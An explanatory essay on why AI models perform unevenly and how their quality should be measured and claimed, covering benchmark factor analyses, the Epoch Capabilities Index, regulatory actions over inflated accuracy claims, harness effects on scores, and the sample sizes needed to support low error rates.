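In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) hypothesise that models are unreliable wherever a task depends on mental functions that leave few traces in text and images. Text and images record what people did, but seldom how they decided to do it. A finished report, for example, doesn't show when its writer realised that the first plan wasn't working. They call these functions cognitive dark matter, and include among them monitoring one's own work, adapting to new rules, common sense and learning throughout life.

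The researchers' main example is a web application for practising three chess endgames, each with a checkmate in one move. They asked three models from late 2025 to build it, ten times each. The models could write a working board with draggable pieces, but often set up invalid positions. In separate sessions, the researchers pointed out the failures to Claude Code, a programming agent, but it kept to the same approach. The application already included a chess library that could have checked the positions.

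Mineault and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 to classify 37 benchmarks that developers had used to present three leading models. Few tested functions such as cognitive flexibility or social reasoning. This supports the claim that developers measure some abilities much more than others, but it doesn't show that missing data about mental processes causes the failures.

Another problem is that the definition of cognitive dark matter assumes the explanation, since it describes abilities that are under-represented in training data and *therefore* poorly learned. Someone could apply the label to any new failure after the fact. Models have also improved a great deal without the kind of data the hypothesis calls for. By the researchers' own figures, the length of task that models complete half the time grew 240-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos.

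Still, the proposal can be tested. Mineault and colleagues want to train models on eye-tracking records, people thinking aloud, and brain activity recorded during complex tasks, with about 500 hours of recordings as a first milestone. If that training improved the listed abilities no more than an equal amount of ordinary data, there would be little reason to keep the hypothesis.

### How a good average hides unreliable areas

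Whatever makes a model weak on some tasks, users have to decide whether to rely on it without knowing which tasks those are. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats this as an economic problem.

He places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The model knows the right answer at points scattered randomly along the line, with an average of λ points per unit of length. Between two known points it makes the best estimate it can. The right answer wanders unpredictably between them (as a Brownian motion, the mathematics of a random walk), so the uncertainty grows with distance from what the model knows. For a task x between known points a and b, the expected squared error is

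σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at either end of the gap and largest in the middle. It averages X/6 over a gap of length X.

Long gaps have a disproportionate effect on average error because more tasks fall into them. Gans compares the model to a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. When points are scattered randomly, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a random task averages 2/λ. The average error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the average error in a gap of average length.

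A benchmark that samples tasks in proportion to how often users encounter them would already include this effect. The average score is misleading when testers give every topic equal weight or choose too many questions from areas where the model does well.

Gans sets the value of using the model on a task x at 1 − σ²(x)/q, where σ²(x) is the model's error on that task and q is the error at which its help becomes worthless. When mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to check, q is low. A user who can't tell where the errors are has to accept all the answers or none, and gains on average only if q is above the model's average error, 1/(3λ).

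If q is exactly at that threshold, the blind user gains nothing on average. A user who could see σ² for each task, and used the model only when it was worthwhile, would gain about 0.34 per task from the same model, compared with 1 from a flawless model.

Gans argues that scaling up a model shrinks all the gaps but leaves their relative unevenness the same, which would help explain why surprising failures persist as benchmark scores rise. The ratio between long gaps and average ones does stay the same, but a calculation from his assumptions shows that a user with a fixed tolerance for error does much better as the model grows.

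| Known points, relative to the blind user's threshold | Average gain for a blind user | Tasks where the model does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 0 | 38% |
| Twice as many | 0.50 | 12% |
| Four times as many | 0.75 | 1% |

In Gans's model, then, scaling alone would make harmful failures rare. But they persist if people give AI systems higher-stakes work as the systems improve. If q falls as fast as λ rises, the harmful share stays at 38%. Harmful failures also persist if new knowledge keeps being added in areas the AI already covers well, a possibility that the basic version of Gans's model leaves out.

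### Can people tell where a model will fail?

Users form expectations of a model from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from a model's success or failure on one question to its chances on another. People generalised in consistent ways, but their predictions didn't match how the models performed. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because its performance matched their expectations less well.

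*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, 2024) found that questions people consider easy tend to be easier for models, so human intuition is some help. But the models made errors at every level of difficulty, and people could not be counted on to spot them at any level. Larger models with more training in following instructions also avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that looked sensible. Both studies tested models that developers have since replaced, so their rates no longer apply.

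Experience in the field may not be enough either. The brand case resembled the consultants' daily work, yet many of them accepted GPT-4's wrong analysis. Gans shows that even a sophisticated user can be slow to learn where a model works, particularly when tasks differ in many ways.

Software may be better than intuition at predicting when a model will succeed. Mineault and colleagues report notable progress on machine-learning systems built for this. A firm could use one to decide which requests to send to a person, but would first have to check its predictions on the firm's own requests. A model's own confidence is a weaker guide, because some recent agents' confidence ratings were poor at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

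### Human experts are uneven too

People's abilities are uneven too. Without any AI, 15.5% of the consultants got the brand case wrong, and a good surgeon may be bad at explaining risks. But human skills tend to come in familiar combinations. Someone who can program a chess board with draggable pieces will usually check that the puzzles on it work, so an employer can infer one ability from the other, but that inference is much less safe with a model.

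Mineault and colleagues add that competent adults often know their weaknesses and make up for them. For example, a student who has put off studying may work twice as hard after a bad mark. People also misjudge their abilities, but the researchers argue that these mistakes are often reasonable inferences from limited experience, whereas current models consistently overestimate what they can do.

They also use METR's data to compare how success falls for people and models as tasks get longer. The curve they fit for people reaches 50% at about 90 minutes, which implies success on about 80% of four-minute tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. A model that also reached 50% at 90 minutes, with the curve typical of models since GPT-4, would succeed on about 92% of the four-minute tasks but only 3% of the 16-hour ones.

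Mineault and colleagues interpret the human advantage on long tasks as a sign that people notice and recover from their mistakes. But on the same curve, people fail one in five short tasks, which is worse than the model. The curve probably also pools people with different skills. If experts finish the long tasks and beginners fail the short ones, the combined curve would be flat even if each person's own success fell steeply with task length.

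## Is there one general ability behind all the scores?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. If a single general ability explained all the scores, a user could choose a model by its average score, and it would seldom matter which tests went into that average.

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The median correlation was 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (One passage in the source swaps the last two figures, apparently by mistake.) A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank in other subjects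 almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

Even so, if scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 implies that two models picked at random will rank in opposite orders on two benchmarks about 23% of the time. If the benchmarks were unrelated, this would happen half the time.

Charles Spearman found a similar pattern in people more than a century ago. Schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed a general factor, g, to account for it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies this idea to the scores of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, treating each model like a person taking a set of tests. Krakauer points out that "general intelligence" in this sense describes correlations between abilities, not simply the number of abilities. A group of models could all be bad at most things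 and still show a strong general factor.

### Old models and new ones

Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing models of very different ages. Here are four invented models.

| Model | Writing score | Arithmetic score |
|---|---|---|
| Old A | 10 | 20 |
| Old B | 20 | 10 |
| New C | 80 | 90 |
| New D | 90 | 80 |

The ordinary correlation between writing and arithmetic scores across all four models is 0.96. But within each generation, the model that writes better is worse at arithmetic, so the overall correlation doesn't help a buyer choose between C and D.

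Epoch AI acknowledges this problem. The models in METR's time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any benchmark would rank those two in the same order. Other benchmarks cover only models released since late 2024, so their rankings have more chance to differ. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common. The 23% estimate is therefore probably too low for close competitors, the models buyers usually compare.

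### How principal component analysis works

Researchers who look for a general factor often use principal component analysis. Suppose each model is a point on a chart, with its mathematics score along one axis and its coding score along the other. If the two scores rise together, the points form a stretched cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. The second is at right angles to the first and covers the remaining spread. With 40 benchmarks the chart has 40 dimensions, but the procedure is the same.

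Each component is a weighted sum of the benchmark scores. If the first one gives every benchmark a positive weight, a model's position along it works much like an average. The share of variance it explains is the part of the total spread between models that lies in that direction. For p tests with the same spread, where every pair has the same correlation r (zero or higher), the first component explains

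(1 + (p − 1)r) / p

| Correlation between tests | Share explained, two tests | Share explained, twelve tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 54% |
| 0.73 | 87% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

A share of 50% means little for two tests, since even two unrelated tests reach it, but it is substantial for twelve. Percentages from analyses with different numbers of tests are therefore hard to compare.

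### What four analyses found

| Analysis | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 LLMs | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 LLMs | A strong general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 LLMs | Three components explain about 97% of variance |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least eight scores, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 | First component explains about half of variance |

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) used factor analysis, a related method that looks for hidden causes of the correlations, and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (the basic skill of predicting text). *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a general factor instead. The two results may be more compatible than they look, because separate factors that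 correlate with one another can share a more general factor.

The *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies a rival way of measuring ability, attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades developing tests that cover most of human intelligence, and AI systems may need a different set. Researchers who include five reading tests and one reasoning test are likely to find a different structure from those who include one reading test and five reasoning tests.

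The 97% in Ruan and colleagues' *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) is the share of variance explained by three components together, not by one general ability. The first component is a weighted average of all the scores, the second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming. The analysis had only seven benchmarks, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). With seven tests, three components would explain at least 43% of the variance even if the tests were completely unrelated.

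Ruan and colleagues have stronger evidence that a few dimensions capture something useful. They used the components to predict performance on complex tasks outside the original seven benchmarks, and their predictions were more accurate than ones based on a model's size or the computing power used to train it. The predictions shouldn't have worked if each new task depended on a separate skill.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the most recent of the four analyses, uses only benchmarks created since 2023. The first component gives every benchmark a positive weight, and the twelve largest weights are fairly even, between 0.19 and 0.30. To check whether the components could be due to chance, Epoch compared them with components from random data of the same shape. The first clearly stood out from the random data, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like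 noise.

A first component that explains half the variance across benchmarks is enough to establish a general dimension, but it predicts scores on a particular benchmark only loosely. If it explains half the variance in a test's scores, knowing a model's position on it reduces the typical error in guessing the score by only about 29%, since √0.5 is about 0.71. On a test where models typically differ from the average by 15 points, the guess would still be off by almost 11 points.

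Many models had no scores on some of the benchmarks, so Epoch estimated the missing scores from the five most similar cases. This common technique assumes some of the regularity that the analysis is meant to detect, so the true share could be lower.

### One ability, or many that rise together?

A large first component, which means that benchmark scores tend to rise together, has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the contingent case, models have many separate abilities, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all.

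Epoch's second component somewhat supports the contingent explanation. Models that scored high on it did well at using computers and completing office tasks, and relatively badly at video and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch concedes that this isn't strong evidence, especially as the component was only borderline significant.

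Scores on an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for would be better evidence. If they also followed the general dimension, that would support the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model on different skills and measure how far each improvement spreads to other skills.

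The distinction matters for unusual uses, such as handling a hospital's rare forms. In the deep case, the hospital could expect better general models to handle those forms better too, but in the contingent case, that improvement might never come unless a developer had a reason to train for it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Whichever explanation is right, a common scale is useful for comparing models tested on different benchmarks. GPT-4's successors, for example, score close to 100% on many benchmarks that once separated models well, so researchers had to replace those benchmarks with harder ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a way to combine the old and new results, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this method. In June 2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

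The method comes from educational testing, where students may sit exams of different difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes on either side of that point. Epoch estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the published scores. Scores from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two.

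The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. In November 2025, it put Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. In September 2026, its page on GPT-6 Astra listed that model at 167.

The next table shows what such numbers mean for two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning tasks and ARC-AGI of visual puzzles. The last row follows from the formula and the published slopes.

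| ECI | Expected on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 167 | 85% | 99% |

The index works well for tracking progress. Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, a comparison that no single benchmark could support. The index is also a reasonable way to make a shortlist, because a model 20 points behind another will probably do worse at most kinds of work.

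The ECI is less suited to choosing between models with similar scores. All the slopes are positive, so the formula predicts that a model with a higher ECI will score higher on every benchmark. If the model with the lower ECI scores higher on one of them, the reversal counts as noise, though it might be the difference that a particular buyer cares about. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and the benchmarks that go into it, but the lowest was 0.46.

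Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists other limits. An ECI value is meaningful only in comparison with other models' values. A highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. Developers can train for particular benchmarks, which would inflate the estimate. A model's value can also shift slightly when Epoch adds data about other models.

Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It explains that a model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with an ECI of 160, but less well in other areas. The mathematics score is the better guide for someone buying a model to check engineering calculations.

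### A perfect correlation between uneven scores

Even a perfect general factor wouldn't make any model equally good at everything. Consider three invented models.

| Model | Summaries | Exceptions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Second | 95 | 60 | 35 |
| Third | 99 | 68 | 31 |

The correlation between the two columns is exactly 1, because each extra point on summaries goes with two extra points on exceptions. A principal component analysis would find one component that explains all the variance. Yet every model scores at least 31 points lower on exceptions than on summaries. The best model gets 1% of summaries wrong and 32% of exceptions wrong.

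Correlation measures whether models keep their relative positions from one test to another. It doesn't depend on the average score on each test. If all three models lost another 40 points on exceptions, the correlation would still be 1.

The general factor is enough to choose among these models, since the third is best at both tasks, but not to decide whether any of them is good enough to use. On the line through these three points, a model with a perfect score on summaries would score only 70 on exceptions. An office that needs 80 on exceptions would have to keep a person on that work, however strong the correlation.

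The ECI formula allows for the same pattern by giving each benchmark its own difficulty. Suppose two benchmarks have a slope of 0.1 and difficulties of 130 and 160. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 88% on the first and 27% on the second. Unequal scores like these are consistent with a general ability. The evidence against it is that some rankings reverse, as shown by the 23% of pairs, the second component and cases such as OpenAI's o3, which was far ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash on recalled facts and far behind it on supplied documents.

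### How the choice of tests changes a total

The ECI infers the difficulty of each benchmark from the scores. Other indices are weighted averages, and someone has to choose the weights. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's Intelligence Index now gives knowledge work, coding, science and a general category a quarter of the weight each. The index went through eight revisions between June and November 2026.

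Two of these came within days of each other. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis released version 4.2, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led and GPT-6 Astra came second, four points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 September, the company released version 4.3, which replaced a command-line terminal test with a harder one and a banking test with one on business workflows. The new tests carried 15% of the weight. Fable 5.1 and Astra now tied at 53, and Astra was six points ahead of Sol. The company also changed how it supplied page images in a document test, but most of the difference probably came from the new tests.

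The scores changed much more than the ranking did. Artificial Analysis reported an index of 63 for Claude Opus 5 in August, but the model's index in version 4.3 was 51. A reader who compared the two numbers without checking the version might conclude that the model had become much worse.

A lead in a weighted average can also be broken down by test. Each test contributes the difference in scores multiplied by the test's weight. The table shows these contributions to Astra's six-point lead over Sol, using scores from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

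| Test in version 4.3 | Weight | Astra's lead over Sol, in points | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal work | 10% | 19 | 1.9 |
| Factual questions, avoiding hallucination | 5% | 41 | 2.1 |
| Factual questions, accuracy | 10% | 4 | 0.4 |
| Business workflows | 5% | 9 | 0.4 |
| Long professional documents | 10% | 4 | 0.4 |

Two measures that together carry 15% of the weight account for about four of the six points. Someone who wants a model to read long documents gets a gain of four percentage points on the long-document test, and has little use for the 19-point gain on terminal work.

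Astra did worse than the older model, Sol, on one test. GDPval-AA compares models' work on tasks from 44 occupations and gives each model an Elo rating, as in chess. Astra's rating was about 45 points below Sol's, which is usually taken to mean that graders would prefer Astra's work in about 44% of direct comparisons. In June, GDPval-AA had the largest weight of any test in Artificial Analysis's index, at 20%. The company had cut that to 10% by September and removed the test in October.

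There is no sign that Artificial Analysis chose the weights to favour anyone. It gave sensible general reasons for its September revisions, including replacing tests that had become too easy and adding private questions that developers can't train on. But a company whose work resembles the tasks in GDPval-AA might reasonably have kept its old weight or raised it.

The tie between Astra and Fable 5.1 also depends on the weight given to each kind of task, and different weights could put either model ahead. Artificial Analysis found Fable 5.1 stronger on long office projects and scientific programming, and Astra stronger on terminal work and business workflows. Astra also cost less than half as much per task.

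### Profiles instead of totals

A profile reports several abilities separately. *A Definition of AGI*, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025, uses ten equally weighted domains drawn from research on human intelligence, including general knowledge, mathematics, vision and long-term memory. GPT-5 scored 57% overall but zero for storing new long-term memories. That zero, which can't be inferred from the total, would matter a great deal to someone who wanted an assistant that learns a customer's habits over months, but hardly at all to someone who wanted a single report summarised.

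Questions in the same broad domain can still demand different things. A refund policy and a detective story both test reading, but the policy may also require working out how one exception cancels another. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) address this by rating each question on 18 scales, for demands such as logical reasoning and specialist knowledge. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

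A general factor defines ability by a principal component that depends on the models and benchmarks in the sample, so adding ten weak models can change it. By contrast, researchers define the demand scales in advance, and a question's level stays the same whichever models attempt it.

The profile can then help predict success on a question the model has never seen. Suppose a model's ability is 4 for general reasoning and 2.5 for keeping track of conditions. The model should be fairly reliable on a refund request that demands level 2 on both. It probably won't be reliable on one that demands level 2 for reasoning and level 4 for tracking conditions, even though an ordinary benchmark would put both refund requests in the same category.

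Zhou and colleagues found that predictions based on these demands were better than those of systems trained directly on the text of the questions, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. Microsoft, whose researchers took part, reported that the predictions were about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, two models from 2024. But if a model usually succeeds, always predicting success would also be highly accurate. A firm that wanted to send risky requests to a person would therefore need to know what share of the failures the system caught.

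The prediction also depends on rating the demands correctly. If the person or program that rates a request overlooks an exception, the request will look easy, and the model may well miss the same exception.

Measuring a profile of abilities takes more data than measuring a single total score. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, its total score has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. If a tester divides the same questions equally among ten abilities, the margin for each is about 8 points, so differences between models that are clear in the total can be too small to detect in the profile.

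## How should a claim about an AI system's quality be stated and tested?

A profile of an AI system's abilities helps only the buyers who see it, and most see an advertisement with a single percentage instead. US authorities have acted against two companies over such percentages.

### Workado: a figure from the wrong kind of text

The company Workado sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. Its customers were mainly marketers, students and other writers. On its website, Workado claimed 98.3% accuracy on text from systems such as ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said the tool was trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries.

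The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, disputed both statements. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online. They trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% figure came from tests on academic text. The students had also published results for other kinds of text, on which the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it identified only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado never tested the detector on the kind of text its customers submitted.

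The FTC then confused two of these figures in its press release. The 53.2% covers only AI-written texts, but the release gave 53% as the accuracy on general-purpose content and quoted an official who said the product "did no better than a coin toss". A coin toss would also flag about half of the AI-written texts, but it would flag about half of the human-written ones too. If half of the test texts were AI-written, and both figures come from the same test, the detector correctly identified about 96% of the human-written texts. The comparison with a coin is therefore fair for a marketer who wants to know whether AI-written copy will be detected, but not for a student who fears a false accusation.

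On the same assumptions, the detector's accuracy would be 91.5% if a tenth of the texts were AI-written and 57.5% if nine tenths were. An accuracy figure for a detector means little unless the seller also states what share of the texts were AI-written.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, forbids the company to make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must also keep its test records and notify subscribers. The order imposes no fine, but each violation could cost the company up to $53,088.

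Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, and it declined. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a requirement to post a statement of the evidence on Workado's website, but the final order contains no such provision, so customers who want to see the evidence still have to ask for it.

### Pieces Technologies: one error per 100,000 of what?

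Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' condition and treatment for staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, it also claimed a critical hallucination rate below 0.001%, which is the same rate expressed as a percentage.

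The Texas Attorney General investigated and concluded that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Its press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), gives no error rate measured by the investigators, so it is weaker evidence of a false figure than the Workado complaint.

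Pieces denied wrongdoing. In a statement quoted in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, it said that it had reported its rate accurately, using an independently developed severity classification, and that the industry had no common classification. The last point is reasonable, but it means that a hospital can't interpret the rate unless the company publishes its own definition of "severe".

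The settlement requires Pieces either to disclose what each metric means and how it is calculated or to have an outside auditor substantiate its claims, according to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye. Pieces must also tell customers about its products' intended uses and their known limitations and risks. The agreement carries no financial penalty and lasts five years, during which the state will check compliance periodically (Rangel, 2024, *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*).

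The advertised rate, as the Attorney General quotes it, does not specify a unit, such as per summary or per sentence. Pieces had announced that it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. A per-summary rate would allow up to 54 severe hallucinations among them, while a per-sentence rate would allow up to 1,080 if the average summary had 20 sentences (an invented figure).

### What a usable claim has to state

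| Element | What the seller should state |
|---|---|
| Task | What the system has to do, and for whom |
| Population of cases | Where the test cases came from and how closely they match the expected use |
| Definition of an error | What counts as an error, who or what judges it, and the unit of counting |
| Results by kind of case | Separate rates for exceptions, emergencies and other cases that matter |
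| Uncertainty | The number of cases of each kind, with a margin of error for each rate |
| Version | The exact model version and the date of the test |
| Surrounding software | The instructions, tools and settings, and how the test counted refusals and technical failures |

A claim about an AI system's quality should state which cases were tested, what counted as an error, and when the test was run. Workado's figure came from the wrong population of cases, and the rate that Pieces advertised needed a definition of an error. The date matters because a model's results can change while its name stays the same. If users will repeat the same request, the claim should also state how often every attempt succeeds (pass^k).

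The FTC ordered Workado to keep records of most of these elements, including the sources of the test data, the share of each class of text, and the reasons the data suit the expected uses. The required records also include any steps taken to keep training data out of the test, and tables that count each kind of right and wrong answer. The list omits the model version and the surrounding software, which can matter as much as the model.

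### How the test set-up changes the score

A scaffold, or harness, is the software that runs a model as an agent. It gives the model instructions and tools, and controls what the model can remember. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and Kimi K2 Thinking's score by up to 15 points.

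The company that hosts a model can matter even more. Epoch AI ran several open models, which anyone can host, through different providers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with some providers and below 40% with others, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some providers cut answers short or returned nothing, and Epoch AI marked a request as wrong if it still failed after up to three retries. The low scores therefore reflect the service more than the model, but a customer of that service would get the same failures.

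Some differences in scores between set-ups are due to chance. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the temperature setting for one model on GPQA Diamond, its scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, these differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of the same set-up varied as much. The Decoder reported the range without that qualification.

Agents' scores also vary between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that a single-run score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. A two-point improvement that a vendor announces from one run may therefore be noise. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computers running the test can add several more points of difference.

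The largest recent difference comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for the same model in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for all developers' models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

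| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. In July 2026, OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. The same two features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

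OpenAI recommends that people comparing models use these settings. That suits OpenAI, but it is also sensible advice for a customer whose product will use them. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models under equal conditions. It is a mistake to compare a score from one setup with a score from the other. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's best score in that harness was 62.7%.

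Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight models with its own runs and found no significant differences, so the comparison gives no clear evidence that developers routinely inflate their scores. Developers had reported seven of the eight published scores. Six of those seven were higher than Epoch AI's, but the average difference across the seven was about one point, which could easily be chance. For a single model, however, the comparison could not have detected a gap smaller than four to six points. It also covers only a simple multiple-choice test, where the surrounding software does much less than in agent tests.

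### Why a random sample misses exceptions

Suppose a company tests its assistant on 1,000 requests chosen at random, and 1% of all requests involve an exception to the rules. The sample will contain about 10 exceptions, though it could contain as few as 4 or as many as 17. Even if the assistant handles all 10 correctly, that is too few to show that it never fails on exceptions.

Ten cases can't support that claim. If the assistant fails on a share p of exceptions, and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

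p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n.

| Cases tested, with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

An assistant that fails on a quarter of exceptions could therefore pass the 10-case test. To show that the failure rate is at most 1%, the company needs to test about 300 exceptions with no failures, or 473 with one. A random sample would need about 30,000 requests to contain 300 exceptions.

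The last row applies to Pieces. To support a severe error rate below 1 per 100,000, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries, or whatever unit the rate is based on, and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours.

An automatic checker would be faster, but it misses errors. The judge in the COPAL test of company policies missed 30% of them. At that miss rate, 300 cases with no detected failures would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1.4%. The calculation also assumes the cases are independent, so 300 copies of one request with the names changed don't count as 300 cases.

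### Sampling exceptions on purpose

To test many more exceptions without testing more requests overall, the company can sort past requests into ordinary ones and exceptions, then draw a separate random sample from each group. Statisticians call this stratified sampling.

For example, the company might test 700 ordinary requests and 300 exceptions. Suppose the assistant gets 14 of the ordinary requests wrong (2%) and 45 of the exceptions (15%). It has then failed on 59 of 1,000 requests, or 5.9%, but this isn't the error rate that customers will encounter, because the test contains 30 times as many exceptions as the company's actual work. To correct for this, the company weights each rate by its share of real requests:

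0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 15% = 2.1%

The assistant is therefore right on about 97.9% of requests, with a margin of error of about 1.0 percentage point. That is only slightly wider than the 0.9 points for a random sample of 1,000. For exceptions alone, the margin is about 4 points, but it would have been more than 20 if the test had included only 10 of them.

The difficult part is finding the exceptions. Searching past requests for words such as "bereavement" or "cancelled" will find the obvious ones, which may also be the ones the assistant handles best. Staff should also read a random sample of the remaining requests and count the exceptions the search missed. If there are too few past cases, testers can write new ones, but these may be easier or harder than real exceptions, and weighting the results can't correct for that.

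### A vague claim rewritten

Suppose the company is an airline supplier that advertises: "Our assistant handles refund requests with 98% accuracy." With the invented results above, a complete version could read:

> The assistant decides whether a refund request in English meets an airline's written policy. In September 2026, the company tested version 3.2, the version customers receive, with the same instructions and booking software they use. The test used 1,000 past requests from one airline, none of which were in the training data: 700 ordinary requests and 300 that involved a written exception. Two experienced clerks agreed on the right decision for each request, and any other decision, or no decision, counted as an error. The assistant got 2% of ordinary requests wrong (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 3.3%) and 15% of exceptions (11% to 20%). Exceptions make up 1% of requests at this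 airline, so the assistant would decide about 97.9% of its requests correctly, give or take one percentage point. The company has not tested requests in other languages.

The original 98% was accurate for this airline. But an airline where a fifth of requests involve exceptions could expect only about 95.4%, and it could not have calculated that from the original claim. A buyer can also check the longer version by running the same test on its own requests before it signs a contract.

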